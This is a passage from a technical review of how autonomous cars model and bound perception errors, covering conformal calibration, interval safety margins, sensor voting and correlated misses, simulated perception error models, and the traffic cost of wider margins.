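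Taylor and colleagues measured what happens when test conditions differ from calibration conditions. They used conformal risk control, a related method that limits an average loss, here the fraction of objects missed in each image. They kept an existing camera detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and adjusted only its confidence threshold, the score above which it reports an object. They set the limit at an average of 20 per cent missed. Because the method corrects for sample size, the average measured on 100 calibration images could be at most 19.2 per cent.

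| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow and sand, each tested separately | The same type of weather | 18.8 to 19.4% |
| Fog | All four types of weather together | 25.1% |
| Night | Clear days | 28 to 36% |

With the mixed threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the 20 per cent limit in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the miss rate at night back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

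A car that uses a separate threshold for each condition must also recognise the condition it is in. The team tried to classify the weather from camera images but could not separate fog from the other types. The study covers missed objects in single images, so it does not show how well a conformal bound on distance or speed would hold up. Such a bound relies on the same assumption, however.

### A confidence level inside the safety rule

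*PURSS* builds a chosen confidence level into the RSS rules. It replaces each perceived value with an interval and allows an action only if that action is safe for every state within the intervals.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the lead car may brake at 8 m/s², and the system measures the lead car's speed with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 m/s. The 68 per cent interval is 29 to 31 m/s and the 95 per cent interval is 28 to 32 m/s. As shown earlier, the lowest speed in each interval is the most dangerous for the car behind. The table gives the extra following distance needed to allow for it.

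| Interval | Lowest lead speed | Added distance | Chance that the true speed is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation (68%) | 29 m/s | 3.7 m | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations (95%) | 28 m/s | 7.3 m | 2.3% |
| 3 standard deviations (99.7%) | 27 m/s | 10.7 m | 0.13% |
| 6 standard deviations | 24 m/s | 20.3 m | One in a billion |

The last row assumes that the normal distribution still holds six standard deviations from the mean, which testing can hardly confirm.

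*PURSS* treats classes in a similar way. If the system is not confident enough that an object is a pedestrian, it uses a broader class that also includes the alternatives. This explains the two error probabilities in Czarnecki's slides. At an error probability of 10⁻⁴, the system may be able to tell whether an object in the lane is a moving vehicle or a stationary obstacle, so the car can choose between following and stopping. At 10⁻⁹, it may know only that something is in the lane, so the car must choose an action that is safe in both cases.

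Setting a separate interval for each input makes the margin longer than the confidence level requires. Suppose the distance reading also has a normal error, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Allowing two standard deviations for both inputs adds 7.3 + 2 = 9.3 m. If the errors are independent, they rarely reach their limits together, so adding about 7.5 m gives the same protection as two standard deviations on a single quantity. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that limits the probability that the true safety envelope is larger than the one the car uses, instead of setting a probability for each input.

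Exceeding the bound does not by itself cause a crash. In the 95 per cent case, the true speed is below the interval 2.3 per cent of the time, but the cars collide only if the lead car also brakes close to its limit while the gap is near the minimum. This argument is reasonable, but it replaces a proof with an estimate of how often these events coincide.

### The objection to probable worst cases

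Koopman and colleagues object to setting a variable to a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem". The equations then look like a proof, but the result depends on a probability that no longer appears in them. The group also declines to feed probability distributions through the RSS equations, because this could remove much of the benefit of a provable rule.

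Taking more readings doesn't solve the problem either, because any series of readings could still be badly wrong. Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car could take enough readings to reduce the probability of this to one failure in a billion hours, because it has to react so quickly.

Koopman and colleagues show why it is impractical to set a bound so extreme that nothing could exceed it. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road stops from 30 m/s in 75 m, but on ice, at perhaps 1 m/s², it needs 450 m. Few people would want to use a car that always kept a distance suitable for ice.

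One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into small, strictly limited domains, such as dry, flat road in clear weather. Engineers prove safety within each domain using limits that hold everywhere in it. The only probabilistic question is whether the car has selected the right domain. When that is uncertain, the car can switch to a more cautious domain. Engineers can also define separate domains for faults, such as a failed sensor.

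For perception, a clear-weather domain might have a distance bound of 1 m and a fog domain 10 m. Setting separate bounds concentrates the uncertainty in identifying the current domain, but does not remove it. Results from Taylor and colleagues suggest that this identification is difficult too, since their software could not reliably recognise fog. Conditions can also change during a manoeuvre. A car that starts braking from 30 m/s on a dry road and reaches ice after 40 m needs 250 m in total to stop, instead of the 75 m it would need if the road stayed dry.

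### Three sensing systems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use redundancy to make sensing failures rare. They expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per million hours, so their target is one accident caused by the car's error per billion hours of driving. Testing a single system against this target would take over a billion hours of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every major update.

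One proposed design combines three sensing systems that use different technologies and classifies a situation as safe or dangerous by majority vote. It therefore misses a dangerous situation only if at least two of the systems miss it.

Let each system have a safety-critical miss with a probability of at most p per hour, and let c measure how strongly the misses of two systems coincide. The probability that both miss is at most cp², and c = 1 if the misses are independent. There are three possible pairs, so the vote fails with a probability of at most

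3cp².

The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either failure is at most 6cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, that is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that engineers can test each system separately on about 10⁵ hours of driving. For 95 per cent confidence, each system would need about 230,000 hours without a failure, which is still less than one four-thousandth of a billion hours.

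Systems that fail independently within each dangerous situation can still have correlated failures on an hourly basis, because a system can miss a danger only when there is one. Suppose dangerous situations arise once in 100 hours, and each system independently misses one in 1,000 of them. Each system then has one miss in 100,000 hours, so p = 10⁻⁵. Any two given systems both miss one situation in a million, so at least two of the three fail together in about three situations per million, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With c = 1, the formula gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The hourly value of c is therefore 100, and the vote's failure rate is 30 times the target.

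Counting failures per situation avoids this. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 test encounters with a pedestrian. They add one to each count, so that a sensor with no recorded failures is not treated as perfect, and estimate failure probabilities of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. If the failures are independent, the vote fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops instead of 1,000 encounters.

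A few shared failures would undo much of this gain. If each sensor failed in 0.2 per cent of encounters and 1 per cent of those failures came from a cause that affected all three, shared causes alone would make the vote fail in 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Werling and colleagues note that the strength of this dependence is hard to estimate because the failures are rare.

### Do camera and lidar fail together?

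Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect different types of sensor to fail nearly independently. Radar works well in bad weather but metal objects can interfere with it, while cameras work poorly in bad weather but handle metal objects well. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that the errors would differ, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting objects that are not there. The recordings described earlier contradict part of this argument. Heavy fog cut a lidar's range to under 20 m, so the lidar would also miss a vehicle at 50 m.

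Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each found. Their data can test the assumption that the two detectors miss objects independently. If they did, the share of objects missed by both would equal the product of their separate miss rates. Dividing the measured share by that product gives c.

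| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 1.8 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 1.5 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 1.3 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 1.2 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 1.5 |

The lidar and camera detectors' misses are correlated at every distance. Within 10 m, the lidar detector misses 16 per cent of all objects but 28 per cent of those the camera detector misses. Some objects are difficult for both sensors. For example, Cao and colleagues found that both detectors missed 82 per cent of distant pedestrians who returned few lidar points.

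A value of 1.8 would do little harm to the RSS calculation, but it cannot be assumed to hold for rare failures. The largest possible c is one divided by the higher of the two miss rates. Beyond 50 m the maximum is only 1.3, so the measured 1.2 is close to it. For two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, c could be as high as 100,000, in which case the second system would add no protection. The measurements also include every labelled object in single images, even those that do not matter to the car, and a badly placed box counts as a miss. They are evidence that the two sensors tend to miss the same objects, but they cannot be used to estimate how often both fail dangerously at the same time.

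Some shared causes of sensor error are already known. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, and that this significantly increased safety violations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise after measurement, such as frozen images, delayed data and wrong calibration between sensors. A calibration fault shifts positions while each sensor still appears to work correctly. If three sensors feed one faulty computer or clock, their errors are not independent.

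Voting can also protect a distance reading from a single large error. In the BMW design that Werling and colleagues describe, each sensor gives a distance at which it would trigger braking, and the car uses the middle one. Suppose the true gap is 90 m and three sensors read 89.5, 90.6 and 120 m. The middle value, 90.6 m, is within 1 m of the truth, while the average is about 100 m. The middle of three readings stays within the bound if at least two readings do.

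### When an error exceeds the bound

The consequences depend on how far the error exceeds the bound. The car in the earlier braking example needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s and, with a 1 m bound, responds when the sensor reads 91 m. If the sensor reads 3 m too long, the car responds at a true gap of 88 m, which is 2 m too late. If it brakes at the planned 6 m/s² throughout, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 2) = 4.9 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in time, so reserve braking power can compensate for a modest excess. If the system never detects the obstacle, the car hits it at 30 m/s.

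Werling and colleagues describe ordinary errors with a continuous distribution but count a very large error as a failure, as if the sensor had not detected the object.

A sensor error that exceeds its bound can also disrupt the software that uses the reading. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a simulated car whose emergency braking module estimates distances from a single camera. The module calculates closing speed from at least six distance readings over the last second. If the distance jumps by more than 4 m, or the detector misses the vehicle it is tracking once, the module discards the track and starts again.

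In tests on 150 scenes, the module reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. In one of the remaining collisions, a jump in the estimated distance reset the track, and the car began to brake only about 0.5 s before hitting the obstacle at 7 m/s. Collecting six readings at ten per second takes at least 0.5 s, during which a car at 7 m/s travels 3.5 m. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car from that speed in 3.1 m, so one reset can use up the whole stopping distance.

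Ordinary errors can cause such jumps. For the single camera in the earlier examples, an error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by 4 m at a range of 60 m, which is about enough to trigger a reset. The danger comes from the half second without a speed estimate, so a designer who checks only the distance bound would miss it.

The opposite fault occurred in two low-speed collisions in the same tests. The estimated distance stayed at about 4.4 m while the car kept closing in, possibly because its own bonnet hid the wheels of the vehicle ahead. The distance error was at most a few metres, but the module calculated a closing speed of zero.

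A similar failure happened on the road in March 2023, when a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. According to Cruise, its software was predicting the movement of the bus's rear section from the front section, and continued to do so after losing sight of the front. The rear section was in plain view and slowing down, but the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars. A bound on the sensors' distance error would not have prevented the collision, because the car relied on a prediction instead of the current measurements.

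A car can respond to a sensor error that exceeds its bound if it detects the error. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that when their monitor finds an implausible value, the planner should replace it with a worst-case assumption. For example, if the lead car's speed is implausible, the planner can treat that car as stopped. This requires a much longer gap, so the automated car brakes, perhaps hard, in the middle of normal traffic.

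### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver looks away. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and a test must confirm that distance. For a top speed of 60 km/h, the minimum is 46 m. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car at that speed stops in 31.5 m, which leaves 14.5 m for errors and weaker braking. The requirement concerns detection range, not the accuracy of the measured distance.

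IEEE 2846 sets out a minimum list of assumptions for safety models such as RSS, according to *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), slides from the group that drafted the standard. One example is how fast a car should assume a hidden pedestrian could be moving. These assumptions set limits on how other road users are assumed to behave, not on perception error, so a manufacturer still has to justify its own bound on that error.

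Three ISO documents cover the development process, and Werling and colleagues found gaps in each when they built the safety case for BMW's system. ISO 26262 addresses hardware and software faults and calls for developers to fix every error they find, which does not suit perception because it will always make occasional mistakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor performing poorly in low sun. For systems that let the driver look away, it suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in vehicles, assumes that developers already have those targets.

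BMW calculated the risk directly. Werling and colleagues estimate how often each dangerous scenario occurs and how often the sensors fail in it, then simulate the outcome many times. In one worked example with invented numbers, the calculation gave 1.1 injuries above a set severity per million hours, about ten times the limit, so the design needed further safety measures. The calculation weights errors of every size by how often they occur and how much harm they do, so it doesn't use a single bound on distance error.

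## Which models treat perception errors as random, and what have they shown?

Random error models describe how often errors of each size occur, which a bound does not specify and a risk calculation like BMW's needs. They can also describe how long an error lasts and how it depends on distance, weather or obstructions. Engineers can use these models to estimate the probability of a collision, but the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, which are hard to measure for rare errors.

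### Independent Gaussian noise

The simplest random model adds a new random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to the true distance at each reading. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that corrects a predicted position with each new reading, also assumes this kind of noise.

The assumption that successive errors are independent fits tracked objects badly. The lidar tracker on the French motorway had a position error with a standard deviation of 0.83 m. If a simulator added independent noise of that size to ten readings a second, the difference between two successive errors would have a standard deviation of 0.83 × √2 = 1.17 m, and a planner that calculated speed from successive positions would make an error of about 12 m/s. The tracker's measured speed error was only 0.39 m/s, so its position errors almost certainly changed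 slowly, as tracked errors usually do. Over a longer period, independent noise makes the simulated test too easy, because the simulated car averages out errors that might persist in a real car until it reaches the obstacle.

Gaussian noise models also leave out missed objects. A simulator can drop each detection at random, but independent misses produce unrealistically short gaps in detection. If a detector finds a vehicle in 80 per cent of images and processes ten images a second, the average gap lasts 0.125 s, and only about one gap in two million lasts a second or more.

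### Gaps in detection

A Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, can produce longer gaps. The vehicle is either detected or missed. Let a be the probability that the next image detects a missed vehicle, and b the probability that the next image misses a detected one. The detector then finds the vehicle in a share

a/(a + b)

of images, and the average gap lasts 1/a images. With a = 10 per cent and b = 2.5 per cent, the detector again finds the vehicle 80 per cent of the time, but the average gap lasts 1 s and 39 per cent of gaps last at least that long. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 m in that time. The two detectors have the same detection rate and pose very different risks.

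In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues proposed the perception error model (PEM), which replaces the sensors and perception software in a simulation. It takes the true list of objects and returns a list with realistic errors, so the simulator need not generate camera images or lidar points. Besides the pedestrian tests described earlier, they simulated a car following another along a straight road to a red light, with the lead car averaging 7, 10 or 15 m/s. A two-state Markov chain determined when the lead car disappeared from the list. They varied the share of time it was visible from 0 to 100 per cent, and the average time between changes up to 10 s.

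The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency until that frequency reached about 75 per cent, then stayed level. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. This is plausible because a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s stops in 1.9 s, so a 2 s gap can hide the whole stop, while a following car at the same initial speed travels 3 m during a 0.2 s gap.

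The 75 per cent figure comes from one version of the Apollo driving software in one scenario, in which the obstacle was always in the car's path. It does not apply to the crossing pedestrian scenario, where the frequent losses of track were the dangerous ones.

In another of the 2020 tests, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car failed even when the reported positions had little or no error. The failure came from the planner, so better sensors would not have helped.

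### Fitting the errors to recorded drives

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted perception errors to data, whereas the 2020 errors were made by hand. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes, each 20 s long, and compared its output with the human annotations.

The model divides the car's surroundings into sectors of 30° and rings 10 m deep, and repeats this grid for four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden to fully visible. Each cell has seven parameters. Two describe the Markov chain for detection, and the other five are the means, standard deviations and correlation of the errors in distance and direction. The distance error is the perceived distance divided by the true distance, and the direction error is the difference in degrees.

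If a cell has a mean distance ratio of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a vehicle at 40 m appears at 42 m on average, and about two thirds of readings lie between 40.4 and 43.6 m. The mean lets the model reproduce a bias that depends on the vehicle's position, but not one specific to a particular vehicle. If a camera places a narrow car 20 per cent too far away in every image, the model represents that error as noise that changes from image to image, which a tracker in the simulation can average away.

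Some cells contain few or no vehicles, so the fitting method pulls each cell's values towards the average of its neighbours, strongly where data are scarce and hardly at all where they are plentiful.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for a front camera, a lidar, and the combination of camera, lidar and radar. They ran Apollo 500 times with each model in three scenarios, and considered any approach closer than 1 m as serious as a collision.

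| Scenario | Front camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps in front of the car | 99.2% closer than 1 m | 0% | 0% |
| The car follows a vehicle at 7 m/s | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not foresee the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this failure. In the combined scenario, the vehicle in front slowed the car down, which prevented many of the near-certain pedestrian collisions. The difference between 61.6 and 59.0 per cent is within the random variation of 500 runs, and zero failures in 500 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

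The fitted model represents a hypothetical car that combines Apollo's software with the nuScenes sensors, so the camera's poor result may reflect that pairing more than cameras in general. The annotations are half a second apart, so the data cannot directly show shorter gaps. The fit matches a detection to a real object only if they are within 10 m of each other, and counts any larger error as a miss. For the single camera in the earlier examples, a one-pixel error at 90 m reaches that limit.

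Piazzoni and colleagues consider a perception error model (PEM) valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Testing this for a model fitted to real data would require physical driving, so they propose the easier but weaker check of whether the model's errors match the real system's in size and distribution. Their model never adds objects that aren't there, because it computes errors only for objects that exist.

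### Imitating a detector with a neural network

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents a PEM that includes ghosts. The PEM is a neural network that takes a map and all the true objects in a scene, and outputs a list of detections like those of a chosen detector. Random numbers for each object select one of many possible error patterns. Because the network processes the whole scene together, it can reproduce errors that depend on other objects. For example, a camera detector may report one car twice, at two distances along the same line of sight, or report the wrong direction for a whole row of parked cars.

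The team trained the network to imitate three camera detectors on nuScenes and measured how closely it matched each one. The table gives the mismatch for one detector, DETR3D. Each figure is the area between the real detector's curve and the model's, plotted against the share of objects found, so zero would be a perfect match.

| Error model | Precision | Position | Orientation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
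| Same Gaussian errors in every scene, with random misses | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Gaussian errors that depend on the object and its visibility | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

Plain Gaussian noise differs from actual perception errors mainly because it ignores where the object is and how much of it the camera can see. Letting the noise depend on these two factors removes three quarters of the position mismatch and almost as much of the orientation mismatch as EMPERROR does. Ghost objects account for much of the rest. When Hanselmann and colleagues removed the part of the network that generates them, the position mismatch rose from 0.053 to 0.115, close to that of the object-dependent Gaussian model.

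They then used the model to search for errors that make a planner crash. The planner, a neural network trained to copy human driving, planned 3 s ahead. For each scene, the search adjusted the random numbers until the planned path hit another object, while keeping each number within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean.

| Detector imitated | Collisions with the real detector | With typical model errors | Worst errors within 1 standard deviation | Worst errors within 3 |
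|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The typical errors led to almost the same collision rate as the real detector, which supports using the model in the detector's place. The worst errors raised the rate by up to 85 per cent, or 2.8 percentage points. They mostly changed the car's speed, such as by making it brake suddenly or accelerate while surrounding traffic stood still.

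These rates reveal weaknesses in a planner but do not predict how often a car would crash, because the search looks for unlucky combinations of errors. Each object has 32 random numbers, and shifting many of them by up to three standard deviations at once would be very rare by chance. Hanselmann and colleagues checked whether the errors were plausible and found that those in successful attacks were similar to or smaller than DETR3D's real errors. The test also checks a single 3 s plan against recorded traffic, so the planner cannot correct itself using the next image.

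### Injecting errors of a chosen type

A simpler way to include ghosts is to insert them by hand. Nascimento and colleagues, whose intersection results appear earlier, inserted their six types of error between the perception and control software. They chose five error probabilities rather than deriving rates from a particular sensor, and combined them with each error type and setting to get 200 conditions of about 50 runs each. Ordinary sensor noise stayed on in every run, including the comparison runs, so the results isolate the effect of the added errors.

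In their statistical tests, the probability of injecting an error explained far more about which runs ended in a collision than the error's type did, with test statistics of 385 and 186. This is partly a result of the design, since a higher probability puts errors into more of the runs. The published odds for each type are also averages over five arbitrary rates, so a car with a different mix of errors would have different odds. The results can therefore be used to rank the error types for this controller, but not to predict an accident rate.

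The team compared permanent errors, which last for the whole run, with intermittent ones, which the software redraws in every 14.5 ms control cycle. Even at a probability of 50 per cent, an intermittent miss lasts only two cycles on average, or 29 ms, and hardly any gap reaches 0.3 s. The experiment therefore covers very short gaps and gaps that last the whole run, but almost nothing in between. In the car-following simulations of 2020, gaps of a few tenths of a second to several seconds accounted for much of the difference. Replacing the separate draws with a Markov chain would produce gaps of these lengths without changing the rest of the method.

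### Controllers designed for lost readings

Simulation tests a controller that already exists. Control theorists also use random error models to design one. Yan and colleagues, whose mix of noise, lost distance readings and bounded bias appears in the first section, combine all three in one equation for the reading y:

y = C x + D w + E v.

Here x is the true deviation from the desired gap and speed, w is the noise, and v is the bias. The matrices C, D and E change whenever a Markov chain switches perception between working and failing modes.

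Their stability test checks whether the average squared deviation stays limited despite the switching. This depends on how long the gaps last as well as how often they occur. In an invented example, the squared deviation grows by 10 per cent in each step without a distance reading and shrinks by 10 per cent in each step with one, and the distance is missing 40 per cent of the time. If the average gap lasts 3.3 steps, the average squared deviation shrinks by 1 per cent per step in the long run. If the average gap lasts ten steps, it grows by 2.6 per cent per step, although the distance is still missing 40 per cent of the time. Growth compounds during a long gap, so the rare runs with very long gaps come to dominate the average. The 2020 simulations showed the same dependence on gap length.

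The method searches for control settings that pass this test and also limit a combined measure of deviations and control effort. In 200 simulated runs, a controller designed this way settled smoothly at the desired gap. The intelligent driver model (IDM), a widely used formula for following another car, failed to settle and sometimes collided.

The loss of 40 per cent of the distance readings in these runs is less severe than it seems, because each step is only 0.01 s long and the average gap lasts 33 ms. At the initial speed difference of 4 m/s, a tracker that kept the last distance through such a gap would be wrong by 13 cm. The noise has a standard deviation of only 1 cm in distance and 5 cm/s in speed, and the bias is also 1 cm, far below the errors of the lidar tracker on the motorway. The IDM may therefore have failed mainly because it was fed raw readings without a tracker.

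Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, used a continuous-time version without bias and with longer gaps, averaging 0.25 s. They ran four controllers (their own design, the IDM, a rule-based controller and a learned one) 500 times in each of three scenarios.

| Lead car | Distance available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
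| Constant speed | 89% of the time | All four controllers settle |
| Speed varies between 5 and 7 m/s | 89% | All four keep control, but the IDM and the rule-based controller follow much less accurately |
| Speed varies between 5 and 7 m/s | 57% | Only the new design settles, and collisions occur after about 4 and 7 s with others |

The two availability rates lie on either side of the 75 per cent threshold from the 2020 simulations. This gives the threshold some support, but the controllers and scenarios differ, and two rates are too few to locate it.

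Neither design limits how hard the car may accelerate. At the start of the simulations, the car is 5 m farther back than it should be and 4 m/s slower than the lead car. The published settings for the working mode then produce acceleration commands of 16.7 m/s² in the first example and 20.1 m/s² in the second, far more than a road car can deliver. A car with real acceleration limits would settle more slowly, and the stability proof would no longer cover it.

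The guarantee also differs from the set-based proofs described earlier, which rule out collisions as long as the error bound holds. A limit on the average squared deviation only makes large deviations unlikely. If the desired gap is 5 m and the average squared deviation is 0.25 m², the car can be out of place by 5 m or more at most 1 per cent of the time. Such a limit is useful for comfort but weak for safety. Yan and colleagues add that their method requires knowing the switching rates and the noise level in advance, and that both may change with weather, traffic and light.

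### Ranges of probability for automatic braking

Measured detection probabilities are uncertain, so Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) give each one as a range in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They use an interval Markov decision process to model a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The model divides the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle into small cells, and gives a range of detection probabilities for each cell. Software called a model checker then calculates the lowest and highest collision probabilities that these ranges allow.

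They obtain the ranges from test readings in three steps:

- They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
- For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability, strict enough that all the intervals together hold with the chosen confidence.
- They widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes between the near and far ends of a bin. A smooth curve fitted to all the readings gives the size of the change.

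In one test, an artificial detector finds the obstacle 18 per cent of the time at 50 m, 50 per cent at 35 m and 82 per cent at 20 m. Within a bin from 32.5 to 37.5 m, the probability of detection falls from 56 to 44 per cent. With about 4,300 readings in each of 42 bins, and a 95 per cent confidence level across all the bins together, the interval for this bin would be roughly 50 ± 2.5 per cent. Widening it to allow for the change in probability within the bin adds another 12 points on each side, so the final range is about 35 to 65 per cent. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer readings, which makes the confidence intervals longer.

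Cleaveland and colleagues also tested the method with YOLO11, an object-detection neural network, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They collected 181,000 readings by driving towards a parked red Toyota Prius 500 times at 6 m/s. They then tested the emergency braking system in 500 runs, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. In 330 runs (66 per cent), the car came closer than 5 m, which counted as a crash. The confidence interval for the true crash rate was 62 to 70 per cent.

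The full method's ranges contained this whole interval at every bin width tested. Without the widening step, the ranges were correct only for narrow bins. An earlier method that treated the measured detection rates as exact was never correct. Such a method can classify an unsafe system as safe.

The high crash rate comes partly from the controller, which has no memory and releases the brakes whenever a reading misses the obstacle. The model treats distance and speed as exact and lets only detection vary. It also makes detection depend only on the current distance, so it does not model gaps in detection the way the Markov chains above do. Each approach to the car produced about 360 readings, which are less independent than the confidence intervals assume. The widening step requires the real detection probability to vary no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues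 found this largely true in their tests but did not prove it.

### Counting the readings before the last safe moment

The braking analysis in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* avoids describing how errors depend on one another. It starts from the number of readings the car is sure to get between its braking threshold and the last safe braking point, which is

k = r f / v, rounded down,

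where r is the length of this buffer, f the number of readings per second and v the speed. In the earlier example, the car that needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s and brakes at a reading of 99 m gets three.

Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 m and the car takes the three readings at true gaps of 97.5, 94.5 and 91.5 m. The car fails to brake in time only if all three readings are above 99 m.

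| True gap | Overestimate that prevents braking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5 m | More than 1.5 m | 31% |
| 94.5 m | More than 4.5 m | 6.7% |
| 91.5 m | More than 7.5 m | 0.62% |

If the errors are independent, the probability that all three readings fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, about 0.013 per cent. If the errors depend on each other in the worst possible way, the first two readings fail whenever the third does, and the probability is 0.62 per cent. If the car meets one stationary obstacle every 100 km, independent errors lead to one collision about every 780,000 km, and the worst case to one every 16,000 km.

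*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* uses both figures. To argue that a car is safe, engineers must show that it meets the target even with the worst dependence between errors. To argue that it is unsafe, they must show that it misses the target even with independent errors, since real errors in successive readings tend to resemble each other. The paper's sample target of one collision in 100,000 km lies between the two figures for the car in this example, so the analysis supports neither conclusion. If the threshold were raised from 99 to 101 m, the car would meet the target even in the worst case. The last reading would then have to be 9.5 m too long, which has a probability of 0.08 per cent, and the worst case would be one collision in about 130,000 km.

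Engineers can avoid assuming a Gaussian distribution by counting how often the last reading exceeds the threshold in tests, counting obstacles on real roads separately, and multiplying the upper confidence limits. In one of the paper's cases, the aim is to show with 90 per cent confidence that fewer than one reading in 1,000 fails and that the road has fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 km. If both true rates are half those limits, about 15,900 readings and 26,500 km of road data give each test an 80 per cent chance of success. If both tests succeed, together they support a rate below one collision per million kilometres. Showing the same thing by driving the complete car would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

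The readings must again come from separate encounters. The paper presents the analysis as a teaching example in which the car drives at constant speed on a straight road, every obstacle is stationary, perception uses no tracking, and needless braking does no harm. If needless braking counted as a risk, raising the threshold would add risk.

### What each family of models can show

| Family | What it represents | Data it needs | What it can show |
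|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | The size of errors in single readings | A mean and a standard deviation | How a car reacts to jitter, but not to lasting errors or misses |
| Fitted PEM with a Markov chain | Position error and detection gaps, by zone and visibility | Recorded drives with annotated objects | How often one driving system fails in a simulated scenario, without ghosts |
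| Learned generative model (EMPERROR) | Position errors, misses and ghosts that depend on the whole scene | Large sets of detector outputs with annotated objects and maps | Plausible errors that make a planner fail, but not how often they occur |
| Error injection | Chosen error types at chosen rates | None for the errors themselves | Which error types a given controller tolerates worst |
| Control model with lost readings, noise and bias | Random loss of readings, Gaussian noise and a bounded bias | Switching rates, noise level and bias limit | Whether the average squared deviation stays limited |
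| Interval Markov model | A range of detection probabilities at each distance | Many readings with known distances | A range for the collision probability in one scenario |
| Component-level braking analysis | The chance that the last readings before the braking limit are too long | Separate test readings and a count of obstacles on the road | An upper limit on the collision rate, whatever the dependence between errors |

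## What does a larger safety margin cost?

A wider margin makes a car brake earlier, keep longer gaps and sometimes brake unnecessarily. In the component-level braking analysis described earlier, raising the threshold from 99 to 101 m had no downside because the analysis assumed that needless braking does no harm. In real traffic, the drivers behind have to react whenever the car brakes, and other drivers move into the gaps it leaves.

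### Longer gaps

In the earlier examples, two cars at 30 m/s needed a gap of 33.75 m with exact readings, and 48.3 m with errors of 1 m/s in each speed and of 10 per cent plus 1 m in distance. If every car was 5 m long and kept the shorter gap, a lane would carry about 2,790 vehicles an hour. At the longer gap it would carry about 2,030, or 27 per cent fewer. The difference hardly matters in light traffic, because a comfortable following distance of 2 s is already 60 m.

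In dense traffic, other drivers are more likely to move into a long gap. If one moves in 15 m behind the lead car, 28 m remain in front of the automated car, which has to drop back 20 m to restore its gap. This adds only 0.7 s of travel time, but the car and the traffic behind it have to slow down. In a 33.75 m gap, the same move would leave less than 14 m, so fewer drivers would try it.

### The car behind

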